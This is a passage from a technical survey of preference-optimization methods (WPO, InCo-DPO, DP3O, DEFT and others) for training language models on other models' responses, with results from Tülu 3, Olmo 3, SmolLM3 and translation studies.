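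Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average it moves in the direction

$$v_\Delta=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The part of $v_\Delta$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive however bad the teachers are. The rest points elsewhere and can do harm. A small step improves the student when

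$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_\Delta\rangle>0$$

Here $e_0$ is the component of the student's direction perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which represents the student's errors. Likewise, $e_\Delta$ is the component of $v_\Delta$ perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which represents the better teacher's errors minus the worse teacher's. The first term is the useful signal, and it shrinks as the teachers become more alike or the student approaches perfection. The condition fails if the better teacher's errors match the student's so much more closely than the worse teacher's do that training mostly reinforces the student's errors.

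In high dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the second term is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs meet the condition once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

The theorem guarantees that the student improves, but the gain can be tiny. With typical teachers in that example, the student can reach at most about 80.2%. If training continued indefinitely, the student would end up pointing along $v_\Delta$, with an accuracy of about 57%, worse than either teacher, so the theorem specifies when to stop. Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained 5.5 points on GSM8K from the Llama pairs, so this mechanism cannot alone explain the gains in language models. The theorem also predicts that a larger delta always helps more, but the gains in the Qwen experiments plateaued.

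Its assumption about errors matters most for borrowed data. Language models learn from overlapping web text, so their mistakes are correlated. If a student shares more mistakes with its larger sibling than with its smaller one, pairs written by those siblings would reinforce the shared mistakes, and pairs from an unrelated family would be better. Curci and colleagues found a small disadvantage for own-family pairs, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not measure which errors the models shared.

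## Methods that adapt borrowed data to the model being trained

A model's own responses differ from borrowed ones in more than how likely the model was to write them, so comparing their effects on training leaves several possible explanations. Methods that alter borrowed data, or the way training uses it, offer another kind of evidence. If making the data more like the model's own writing leads to greater improvement, distribution mismatch was part of the problem. When a method helps without reducing the mismatch, something else was limiting the model. Simple mixing, as in Li and Khashabi's experiments, changes too much at once to distinguish between these explanations.

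### Weighting pairs by how likely they are

DPO gives every pair the same weight, even if the model being trained would never write anything like either response. Weighted preference optimization (*WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the responses and labels and changes only how much each pair counts.

One method starts from a hypothetical way to turn a fixed dataset into on-policy data. The current model writes two responses to a prompt from the dataset, and the pair is kept only if the dataset already contains that exact pair with a label. This would be impractical because the model would almost never reproduce a stored response word for word. But over infinitely many attempts, each stored pair would appear in proportion to the product of the model's probabilities for its two responses. A developer can therefore skip the sampling and multiply each pair's DPO loss by that product.

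For long responses the raw product is unusable, because it is tiny and varies by many orders of magnitude. Zhou and colleagues replace each response's probability with a per-token average, corrected for the model's confidence:

$$w(x,y)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t}{s_t}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t$ is the probability that the current model assigns to the $t$-th token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The term $s_t$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary at that point, which equals the average probability of a token that the model samples there. Dividing by $s_t$ keeps a response from losing weight merely because the prompt is open-ended and many continuations are plausible. The weight of a pair is $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$.

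Suppose that at every step a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so $s_t$ is 0.46. A ten-token response that uses the first token six times, the second three times and the third once, which is typical of the model's own samples, has a weight of 0.89. A response that uses them two, three and five times has a weight of 0.43. A pair of responses of the first kind has a weight of 0.78 and a pair of the second kind 0.19, so the first pair counts about four times as much. With raw probabilities, it would count 1.7 million times as much.

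Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback's pairs and averaged results over five runs. DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Zephyr's SFT checkpoint, a Mistral model, from 9.5% to 20.6%, and WPO raised it to 24.4%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the rate from 26.0% to 28.2%, and WPO raised it to 33.8%. Both methods used the same pairs and labels, so this is fairly direct evidence that mismatch between the borrowed data and the model was limiting DPO's gains.

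The weights may also help partly by acting as a quality filter, since UltraFeedback includes responses from weak models such as Pythia-12B, and any competent model would assign low probability to clumsy text. This could be tested by computing the weights with a different model of similar ability. If those weights worked just as well, the mismatch with the particular model being trained would not explain why they help.

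Most of WPO's gain came from weighting pairs by how likely the model was to generate the rejected response. This weighting alone worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting only by the chosen response did worse than plain DPO in most settings. This fits the theoretical concern that training a model to reject text it would never generate mostly reinforces what it already does. It also suggests that chosen responses from another model are less of a problem than rejected ones.

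The improvement did not extend to tests with checkable answers. Llama's average on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 71.6 after DPO and 70.2 after WPO, and its GSM8K score fell from 74.7 to 72.0. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that WPO does not fully close the gap with on-policy training.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that WPO's weights are missing a divisor. A correct weight divides the current model's probability of a response by the probability that the original source would produce it, because a dataset overrepresents responses its source was likely to produce. Without that divisor, WPO's correction is exact only if the source was equally likely to produce every response. In their tests, WPO did slightly better than DPO in three of four summarization runs and worse in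 both chatbot runs. But these tests are weak evidence about borrowed data, because each model trained on pairs from its own SFT checkpoint, which left little mismatch to correct. The correct weights cannot be calculated for UltraFeedback anyway, because outsiders cannot obtain the probabilities that GPT-4 or Bard assigned to their responses.

### Another model's opening, the model's own continuation

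A different approach is to write new responses that combine both sources. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) began with a comparison in which three models and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. The reward model ArmoRM then paired the best and worst responses from each set of five.

For the Mistral SFT checkpoint, Qwen's pairs led to a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than the model's own. They led to lower win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (46.9% against 48.1%) and Gemma-2-9B-it (65.8% against 68.4%), though the Llama difference is smaller than the sampling error on a benchmark of 805 prompts. ArmoRM had scored Qwen's responses higher than each model's own. Wang and colleagues conclude that mismatch matters less for a model with little post-training, such as the Mistral one. However, the Mistral model's own responses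 were also much worse than Qwen's, so it had more room to improve by training on better ones.

The choice of outside model made a larger difference. Gemma reached 65.8% with Qwen's responses and 65.9% with those of Llama 3.3 70B, although those two models come from families with different pretraining. It reached only 57.2% with Athene-70B's responses.

InCo-DPO tries to keep the quality of the outside responses while losing little of the model's own style:

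1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the first few tokens of an answer. Wang and colleagues tried two, four and eight.
2. The model in training continues from there to the end. It samples at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.8, which keeps it closer to its most probable wording.
3. After five such answers, ArmoRM scores them all.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, and ordinary DPO follows.

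Four tokens can matter because an opening commits the model to a kind of answer. Without a supplied opening, the model declined to answer one prompt that asked for a specific event. Given the opening "A few years ago", it described an event in detail, and its reward rose. With openings of under ten tokens, the average reward rose quickly and the answers stayed nearly as typical of the model as before. Longer openings added little, and beyond 50 tokens the reward fell.

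The same example suggests a risk. An opening that leads a model past a refusal is useful when the request is harmless, but it would train the model to comply when the request is dangerous. Wang and colleagues did not test for this.

Compared with training on Gemma's own responses, InCo-DPO raised Gemma's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 68.4% to 71.9%. It also raised the score from 56.8% to 60.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. Llama's scores rose from 48.1% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 35.2% to 37.9% on Arena-Hard. With prompts from HelpSteer2 instead of UltraFeedback, InCo-DPO's advantage for Gemma on AlpacaEval 2 grew to 7.3 points.

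Some of the gain may come from the lower temperature and the learning-rate tuning, not the borrowed openings. When Gemma continued Qwen's openings at the usual temperature of 0.8, it scored 70.6%, so the lower temperature could account for about a third of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for InCo-DPO but used published settings for the runs on a model's own responses.

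A model can also rewrite a complete outside answer in its own words, but the results depended on the prompt. A rewriting prompt that suited Gemma did not work for Llama, and could produce responses that ArmoRM scored below Llama's own answers. Work on SFT also uses rewriting. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes rewriting the training answers to bring them closer to the model's own distribution, then weighting them to correct the remaining mismatch. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the rewriter.

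That second paper gives a reason why very unlikely answers can destabilize SFT. Imitating a fixed answer is mathematically equivalent to sampling from the model and learning only from samples that match the answer, each weighted by one over the answer's probability. If the model would write the answer once in 10,000 attempts, a match is rare but counts 10,000 times, which makes the training signal erratic. The paper offers this only as an interpretation of SFT, which does not actually sample from the model.

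The simplest adaptation, advised by Rafailov and colleagues, is SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) tests preference training with and without this step. It also reports that when a model had written six responses per prompt, DPO in several cases did better with two chosen at random than with the best and worst. This raises a doubt about InCo-DPO, which trains on the best and worst responses.

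### Mismatch at equal response quality

Wang and colleagues measured each dataset's average reward and its WPO weight, which they call the consistency weight, for the model being trained. In their Gemma results, quality stays nearly fixed while the mismatch varies.

| Responses used for DPO | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
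| Qwen's, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen's opening, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Gemma's own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |

In the first three rows, the reward is almost constant and both win rates rise with the consistency weight. Reducing the mismatch therefore still seems to help when quality, as measured by ArmoRM, is about equal. Quality also seems to matter, because the last two rows have nearly the same consistency weight and the responses with the higher reward did better by 3.5 and 4.0 points.

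Results from adding WPO's weights give some further support. The weights raised Gemma's AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.3 points with the rewritten responses, which still had much of the mismatch, and by 1.2 points with InCo-DPO's responses, which had little. This pattern is expected if the weights work by correcting mismatch, although the difference was smaller on Arena-Hard, where the gains were 4.1 and 2.9 points.

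Llama's results fit this account less well. When Wang and colleagues trained it with WPO on four of its own responses and one of Qwen's per prompt, its Arena-Hard score fell from 21.2% to 16.4%. Even with InCo-DPO's responses, adding the weights lowered the score from 37.9% to 26.7%. They suspect that WPO made Llama forget earlier training. Zhou and colleagues had used a similar mixture, with GPT-4 Turbo as the outside model, and WPO improved the same Llama model. The two groups mostly reported different benchmarks, but both used AlpacaEval 2, on which Llama reached 45.8% in one study and 36.1% in the other.

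The equal-quality comparison covers one model and one reward model, and an average reward can hide differences in how far apart the chosen and rejected responses are. The comparison also doesn't identify the cause of the mismatch. Gemma may assign low probability to Qwen's text because Google pretrained it on different documents, or because post-training changed how it lays out answers. Measuring the consistency weight with Gemma's base model as well would help distinguish these two causes.

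### Improvements that leave the mismatch in place

Several methods from 2026 improve training on fixed pairs without making the responses more like the model's own. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) studied why iterative DPO usually beats a single round of training on fixed data. In iterative DPO, the model generates new responses between rounds, and a separate preference model labels them. Zhang and colleagues suspected that using this preference model explained part of the advantage, which most researchers attribute to the new responses.

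They tested this with small Pythia models and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model labeled the pairs and defined the true preferences. The separate preference model predicted those preferences more accurately than the DPO policy, even though both started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs.

Their method, DP3O, passes this better judgment to the policy. It first trains a preference model on the fixed pairs, which then gives the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response of a pair really is better. DPO treats that probability as 1, whereas DP3O trains the policy toward a softer target:

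$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With $\hat p=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the target is 0.8. DPO would keep pushing the two responses apart indefinitely, while DP3O stops once the policy implies an 80% preference for the chosen response. A pair of nearly equal responses therefore changes the policy less.

For Pythia-2.8B, the average win rate was 63.3% with DPO, 68.0% with DP3O and 72.7% after three rounds of iterative DPO. Training took 0.9, 1.6 and 2.7 hours, respectively. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but on these figures it closed only about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. It did so without any new responses, so mismatch cannot fully explain DPO's lower score. On UltraFeedback, the gains were smaller, from 15.1% to 17.6% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 19.3% for a Llama 3 model.

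Softer targets may be especially useful for borrowed labels of uncertain quality. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, DP3O's win rate was 59.6%, compared with 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for DPO.

Filtering by distribution provides more direct evidence against mismatch being the main obstacle. In *DEFT*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate each token's share of the chosen responses in a dataset and subtract its share of the rejected ones. If "sorry" makes up 0.4% of the chosen text and 0.1% of the rejected text, its score is 0.3 percentage points, while a word that is equally common in both scores zero. They multiply each token's score by the average log-probability the model gives that token over a response, then add up the results. A low total means the model gives little probability to the words that mark preferred answers.

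DEFT keeps the 5% of the data with the lowest totals, so it selects examples that differ from what the model would write. During training it also rewards the model for raising the total. Using HH-RLHF with added ChatGPT responses, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and scored its answers with a reward model. DPO on all the data scored 70.6, and DEFT with DPO scored 72.7. Most of the gain came from the filter, since DPO on the filtered data scored 72.4 without the extra reward. Filtering also cut training time from almost 49 hours to just over three.

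Selecting the same amount of data by high likelihood instead gave a score of 64.3, well below the score from training on all the data. If mismatch were the main problem, the most likely examples should have been among the best. Li and Khashabi also got disappointing results when they selected the most probable UltraFeedback pairs. Mismatch could still be harmful, since high-likelihood text may be short or bland. But the result shows that removing mismatch by selection can discard what the model most needs to learn.

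Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from One Another*, a workshop poster at the ICML machine-learning conference, aim to transfer specific strengths between models when neither is better overall. One model, the generator, writes both responses to a mathematics problem, and the rejected one contains a deliberate, local fault. The poster lists three such faults:

- **Logical inconsistency:** the solution starts correctly and then applies a rule that contradicts it.
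- **Premature conclusion:** the reasoning stops too early.
- **Subtle hallucination:** the mathematics is right, but the response cites an invented outside justification.

Because one model writes both responses, they mostly share its general habits, which avoids the shortcuts that Curci and colleagues found in pairs from two different models. Some shortcuts could remain, such as length, since a solution that stops early is also shorter. When Qwen3-4B was trained with Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 as the generator, it moved toward Nemotron's preferences on problems where those were better and largely kept its own elsewhere. *Learning from One Another* reports consistent gains in mathematical reasoning, but the method's value for open-ended conversation or safety is unknown.

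### What each method requires

Most of these methods use only text from the other model. In *CTPD*, Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026) also use its probabilities. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with Qwen 2.5 14B as the teacher, matching stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both tokenizers. They used the teacher in place of the usual reference model. To identify which parts of a response matter most, they used two further versions of the teacher, one trained to prefer the chosen responses and the other to prefer the rejected ones.

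The student averaged 65.6 on six benchmarks with DPO and 67.4 with CTPD. The average fell to 65.3 when the student itself served as the reference, and to 65.9 when versions of the student set the weights. So most of the gain depended on information from the stronger model rather than on a better fit between the data and the student.

| Method | New responses | Reward or preference model | Another model's probabilities |
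|---|---|---|---|
| WPO | None | None | No |
| InCo-DPO | Five per prompt, with openings from a stronger model | Yes, to choose the pair | No |
| DP3O | None | Yes, trained on the same pairs | No |
| DEFT | None | None for the filter | No |
| Localized faults (Su and colleagues) | Both responses, from the generator | None | No |
| CTPD | None | Two specially trained versions of the teacher | Yes |

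A developer who has only a public dataset and the model to be trained can use WPO, DP3O or DEFT. InCo-DPO takes more resources, although with two answers per prompt it matched the result of using five of Gemma's own. It also reuses much less of the dataset. Wang and colleagues took only the prompts from UltraFeedback, then generated new responses with Qwen and the model being trained and labeled them with ArmoRM.

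## The record of open models trained on other models' preference data

Since 2023, developers have trained on other models' preference pairs simply to get a good model, usually as one step among several. Their releases show whether these pairs still help in a full post-training pipeline, though they are weaker evidence about causes than controlled comparisons. A few developers have also published useful comparisons of their own.

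### UltraFeedback's early users

Hugging Face's Zephyr, released in October 2023, did much to make UltraFeedback the usual choice of open preference dataset. Its developers started from the Mistral-7B SFT checkpoint that later studies reused, and ran DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs. None of the 17 models that generated the dataset's responses was a Mistral model. A month later, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2, which applied the same DPO step to Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Ten of the 17 models descend from the first or second generation of Llama, so Tülu 2 was more closely related to the dataset's sources than Zephyr was.

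In 2024, Tülu's developers trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. UltraFeedback gave the best results, ahead of several datasets in which people had judged the responses. Better preference data also improved performance more than switching from DPO to reinforcement learning did. But the 14 datasets differ in prompts, size, response quality and labels, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much it matters which models wrote the responses.

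SimPO used UltraFeedback in two ways that same year. It kept the dataset's responses for starting models that had been through SFT only, but kept just the prompts for models with more post-training. Each of these models wrote five new responses per prompt, and a small preference model picked the best and the worst. The aim was to bring the data closer to what each model would itself write. Since then, "trained on UltraFeedback" has been ambiguous, because it can refer to the 2023 responses or to new ones from the model being trained.

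### Tülu 3

Tülu 3's preference data combined responses from other models with responses from its own SFT checkpoint. For each prompt, the developers drew four models at random from a pool of 22, an updated version of UltraFeedback's pool with Llama 3.1 in place of Llama 2. For some prompts, one of the responses came from the SFT checkpoint. GPT-4o rated the responses on UltraFeedback's four criteria, and the developers converted the ratings into preference pairs. The final dataset for the 8B model has 271,409 pairs, of which 19,444, or about 7%, are in the subset labelled on-policy.

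The developers tested the value of this on-policy part by keeping the prompts fixed and changing which models generated the responses. One mix used only other models' responses, another included one response from the 8B SFT checkpoint in every pair, and a third combined the two kinds of pair. Including the checkpoint's responses improved the average benchmark score over the mix that used only other models' responses. *Tülu 3*, a blog post about the release, reports that the gains matched what closed laboratories were already getting from their own models' responses. It also gives a legal reason for those laboratories' choice, which is that GPT-4's terms of service forbid them to train on its output.

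Even the most strictly "on-policy" mix in this test paired the model's response with one from another model. Because the pool included 70-billion-parameter models, the 8B checkpoint's response probably lost most comparisons and was usually the rejected one. If so, the result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that distribution mismatch does more damage in rejected responses than in chosen ones. The test doesn't show that Tülu 3 would have done better with pairs written entirely by itself.

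The choice of model used to label preferences had little effect on average performance. The developers had five language models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. GPT-4o's labels produced the highest average, and Llama 3.1 405B's produced one 0.1 points lower. Average performance also stayed about the same when the developers recombined UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt to expand the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs.

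The age of the responses seems to have mattered more. Tülu 3's final mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and by 3.3 for the 70B model. The developers suspect the gain was larger at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than their 70B checkpoint. If they are right, a public preference dataset becomes less useful as newer models improve, regardless of their pretraining.

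### Olmo 3's reasoning model

The most detailed public record covers the Allen Institute for AI's next generation of models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of their development, including the pretraining data. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both learned from preference pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, following the delta learning recipe of Geng and colleagues.

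For Think, the developers collected 200,000 such pairs, with both Qwen models in their reasoning mode. They used just two models because a pool like Tülu 3's needs many different ones, and few open models produced visible reasoning.

The developers compared SFT and DPO on the same Qwen responses, starting from a development version of the 7B model. The average below covers ten benchmarks, including AIME (a mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

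| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (wrote the chosen responses) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (wrote the rejected responses) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after its first SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

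Additional SFT lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven and lowered three. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems when allowed up to 32 attempts at each, so the training did more than raise the probability of correct answers the model could already produce.

Imitating Qwen3 32B made the student worse, which is odd because Qwen3 32B scores 13 points higher. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that Qwen3 32B's responses were weaker than those the student had already learned from in the first SFT stage. Most of those roughly 2.3 million responses came from DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the Qwen team.

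Olmo 3's training before DPO also makes it a weaker test of transfer across pretraining. The Allen Institute pretrained the base model independently of Qwen, on about 6 trillion tokens. But before DPO, the model learned to imitate a Qwen model on well over a million examples, so it probably no longer assigned a very low probability to text in Qwen3's style. This resembles the SFT step that Rafailov and colleagues recommend before DPO, but on a much larger scale.

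### Olmo 3's mixture for direct answers

The preference data for Instruct has about 260,000 prompts. According to Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, it breaks down as follows:

- **Two-model pairs (125,000):** Qwen3 32B's response over Qwen3 0.6B's, with reasoning switched off.
- **Judged pairs (125,000):** responses from a pool of 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 selecting the better and the worse.
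- **Conversations of several turns (10,000):** pairs that differ only in the last turn. The two Qwen models wrote some of these last turns, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 wrote the others.

UltraFeedback survives in this mixture only as a source of some 22,000 prompts. About 27,000 prompts concern safety.

Ettinger and colleagues first tried to produce the judged pairs by updating the older pipeline with a better judge and newer models in the pool, but the new data did no better than the preference data from OLMo 2. They attribute this to the pool, where almost all the new models were good, so the chosen and rejected responses barely differed. To widen the gap, they made sure that weak models contributed a response to every prompt, then always used the worst response as the rejected one. The averages below cover nine benchmarks.

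| Preference data | Average | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (development SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Updated pool and judge | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
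| Two-model pairs only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Two-model and judged pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The two kinds of pair have different strengths, and the developers conclude that they complement each other. The evidence for this is weaker than the averages make it look. Combining both kinds scores 2.8 points higher on average than using the two-model pairs alone, but about 70% of that lead comes from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rises from 49.5 to 66.9. The rest comes mainly from IFEval and AlpacaEval 2.

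These results partly conflict with those of Curci and colleagues, who found that pairs from two fixed models did worse than OLMo 2's judged data. For Olmo 3, the two-model pairs did better. This may be because the Olmo 3 checkpoint was a much stronger student and had little left to learn from OLMo 2's older responses. One of Curci and colleagues' students, OLMo2-1B-SFT, solved 14.6% of a set of MATH problems, while the Olmo 3 checkpoint scored 65.5% on a similar test.

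Olmo 3's developers noticed the same length shortcut that Curci and colleagues did, and removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the resulting model, which gave shorter responses, was better after reinforcement learning.

### Gains at each stage

After DPO, both Olmo 3 models went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage the model writes its own responses and receives a reward when a program confirms, for example, that an answer is correct. For open-ended questions, a language model assigns the reward instead. The table shows the 7B models' scores after each stage.

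| Benchmark | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
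| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

At 32 billion parameters, DPO on other models' responses raised Instruct's MATH score from 74.4 to 86.6 and its chat win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2% to 69.7%, although its safety average fell by about three points. Some of the gain in mathematics may be the recovery of an ability the model already had. The developers had started Instruct's SFT from the Think checkpoint, which already scored 94.4 on MATH when it could reason at length, and DPO tends to lengthen answers.

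In a separate test with the 7B Think model, the borrowed preference pairs still helped when reinforcement learning was also used. The average score rose from 70.1 after SFT to 71.9 with reinforcement learning alone, 72.7 with DPO alone, and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. These are single runs, but the ranking is plausible because a model that starts out better can learn more from its own attempts.

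Borrowed text also caused problems that benchmark averages would not reveal. Geng and Lambert recall development models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The developers filtered the chosen responses for mentions of other companies' models, but not the rejected ones. They also had trouble predicting which prompts would help; adding more programming prompts, for example, lowered programming scores. AlpacaEval 2 scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 two-model pairs, while AIME scores were still rising.

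### SmolLM3 and a 2026 release

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in July 2025, also used preference pairs that favor Qwen3 32B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's to train its reasoning mode. For its direct-answer mode, its developers reused Tülu 3's preference data, which the Allen Institute had built for models based on Llama. Geng and Lambert say the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 teams converged on a similar setup. The two teams' use of this recipe on differently pretrained models is good evidence that it works, but weaker evidence that it is the best available, because both teams had the same short list of open reasoning models to choose from.

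Other developers have moved toward using their own models' text for at least part of the data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage with more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction-following and safety. For the chosen responses in the safety data, the developers compared refusals written by people with refusals the SFT model wrote when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) led it to refuse. They adopted the model's own refusals. The comparison doesn't show how refusals from another model would have performed.

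### A reuse test in translation

Few developers have trained a model on exactly the same preference pairs that were collected for another model. Machine translation provides a clear case. *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (Zhu, Trenous and colleagues, 2024) describes MAPLE, a dataset built to improve VicunaMT, a 7B translation model descended from LLaMA. MAPLE covers translation between English and German and between English and Chinese. Each source sentence has one human reference translation and four translations by VicunaMT. Two professional translators scored all five from 1 to 6.

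They then trained VicunaMT, Mistral-Instruct and BLOOMZ on the same 4,400 training examples. The three models are similar in size but were pretrained differently, and all had already undergone SFT on the same 30,000 translated sentences. The table gives COMET scores, which automatically estimate human ratings of translations.

| Model | Before | SFT on the references | SFT on the top-scored translations | Preference training |
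|---|---|---|---|---|
| VicunaMT | 81.25 | 82.07 | 82.06 | 83.00 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 81.03 | 81.79 | 81.62 | 82.56 |
| BLOOMZ | 77.57 | 77.53 | 77.72 | 78.42 |

VicunaMT gained 1.75 points from preference training, Mistral-Instruct 1.53 and BLOOMZ 0.85. Part of each gain came from seeing good translations, which SFT can also provide. Preference training beat SFT on the top-scored translations by 0.94 points for both VicunaMT and Mistral-Instruct, and by 0.70 for BLOOMZ. By this measure, a model from another family got about as much from the comparisons as the model that had written the translations.

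The results by language suggest that gaps in pretraining do not consistently limit the gains from preference data. Zhu and colleagues note that BLOOM's pretraining corpus did not deliberately include German, and BLOOMZ gained only 0.5 points in translation from English into German, while the other two models gained 1.6 and 1.7. But LLaMA's corpus did not deliberately include Chinese, and VicunaMT made its largest gain, 3.0 points, in translation from English into Chinese.

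Unlike DPO, the method uses the size of the difference between two human scores as well as their order, which may help the data transfer. Without the sizes, VicunaMT reached only 82.22 and Mistral-Instruct 81.92, barely better than SFT on the references. So for both models, most of the benefit beyond imitation depended on careful human scoring. The experiment also tested transfer in only one direction, because nobody collected translations by Mistral-Instruct or BLOOMZ and scored them the same way. Mistral-Instruct might have gained still more from scored translations of its own.

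*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) compares preference data built from a model's own translations with data built from several systems' translations. The model trained was ALMA-13B, a translation model based on Llama 2. In the multi-system data, the candidates for each sentence were ALMA's translation, GPT-4's and a human reference. In the single-system data, ALMA wrote 50 candidates for each sentence. An automatic metric picked the chosen and rejected translations in both.

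They conclude that ALMA's own translations worked about as well as the mixed pool and gave more consistent results across metrics. They also removed one system at a time from the mixed pool. The scores below come from xCOMET, the metric used to pick the translations.

| Candidates | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 87.80 | 91.91 |
| ALMA, GPT-4 and human reference | 89.95 | 92.75 |
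| Without ALMA | 89.59 | 92.74 |
| Without GPT-4 | 88.81 | 92.22 |
| Without the human reference | 89.91 | 92.44 |

Removing ALMA's own translations barely reduced the gain from training, while removing GPT-4's eliminated about half of the gain into English and more than half out of English. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's higher quality. In this case, text from another model was also easier to learn from than text from people. Training with the human references in the pool made the model's translations out of English share less wording with the test references, while training without them increased the overlap. GPT-4's translations did not have this side effect.

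### What releases leave out

These releases show that reusing preference data can work at scale. Developers have improved models built on Mistral, Llama, Olmo and SmolLM bases with preference pairs written largely or entirely by models from other families, sometimes using datasets of more than 250,000 pairs. A difference in pretraining therefore does not usually make such pairs useless.

It is much harder to tell how often reuse fails. Developers publish the recipe they shipped and usually don't report the datasets that made a model worse. Olmo 3's failed update is known because the developers found a fix and described both. Other releases may have had many similar failures, some of which could involve pretraining.

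Releases also change many things at once. Olmo 3's developers tried several learning rates, dataset sizes and length limits, then chose among the results partly by reading the models' answers. Geng and Lambert report that one SFT checkpoint scored lower than another before DPO but much higher after it. A published gain is therefore specific to a combination of checkpoint and data, and a developer who trains another model on the same pairs may see a quite different gain.

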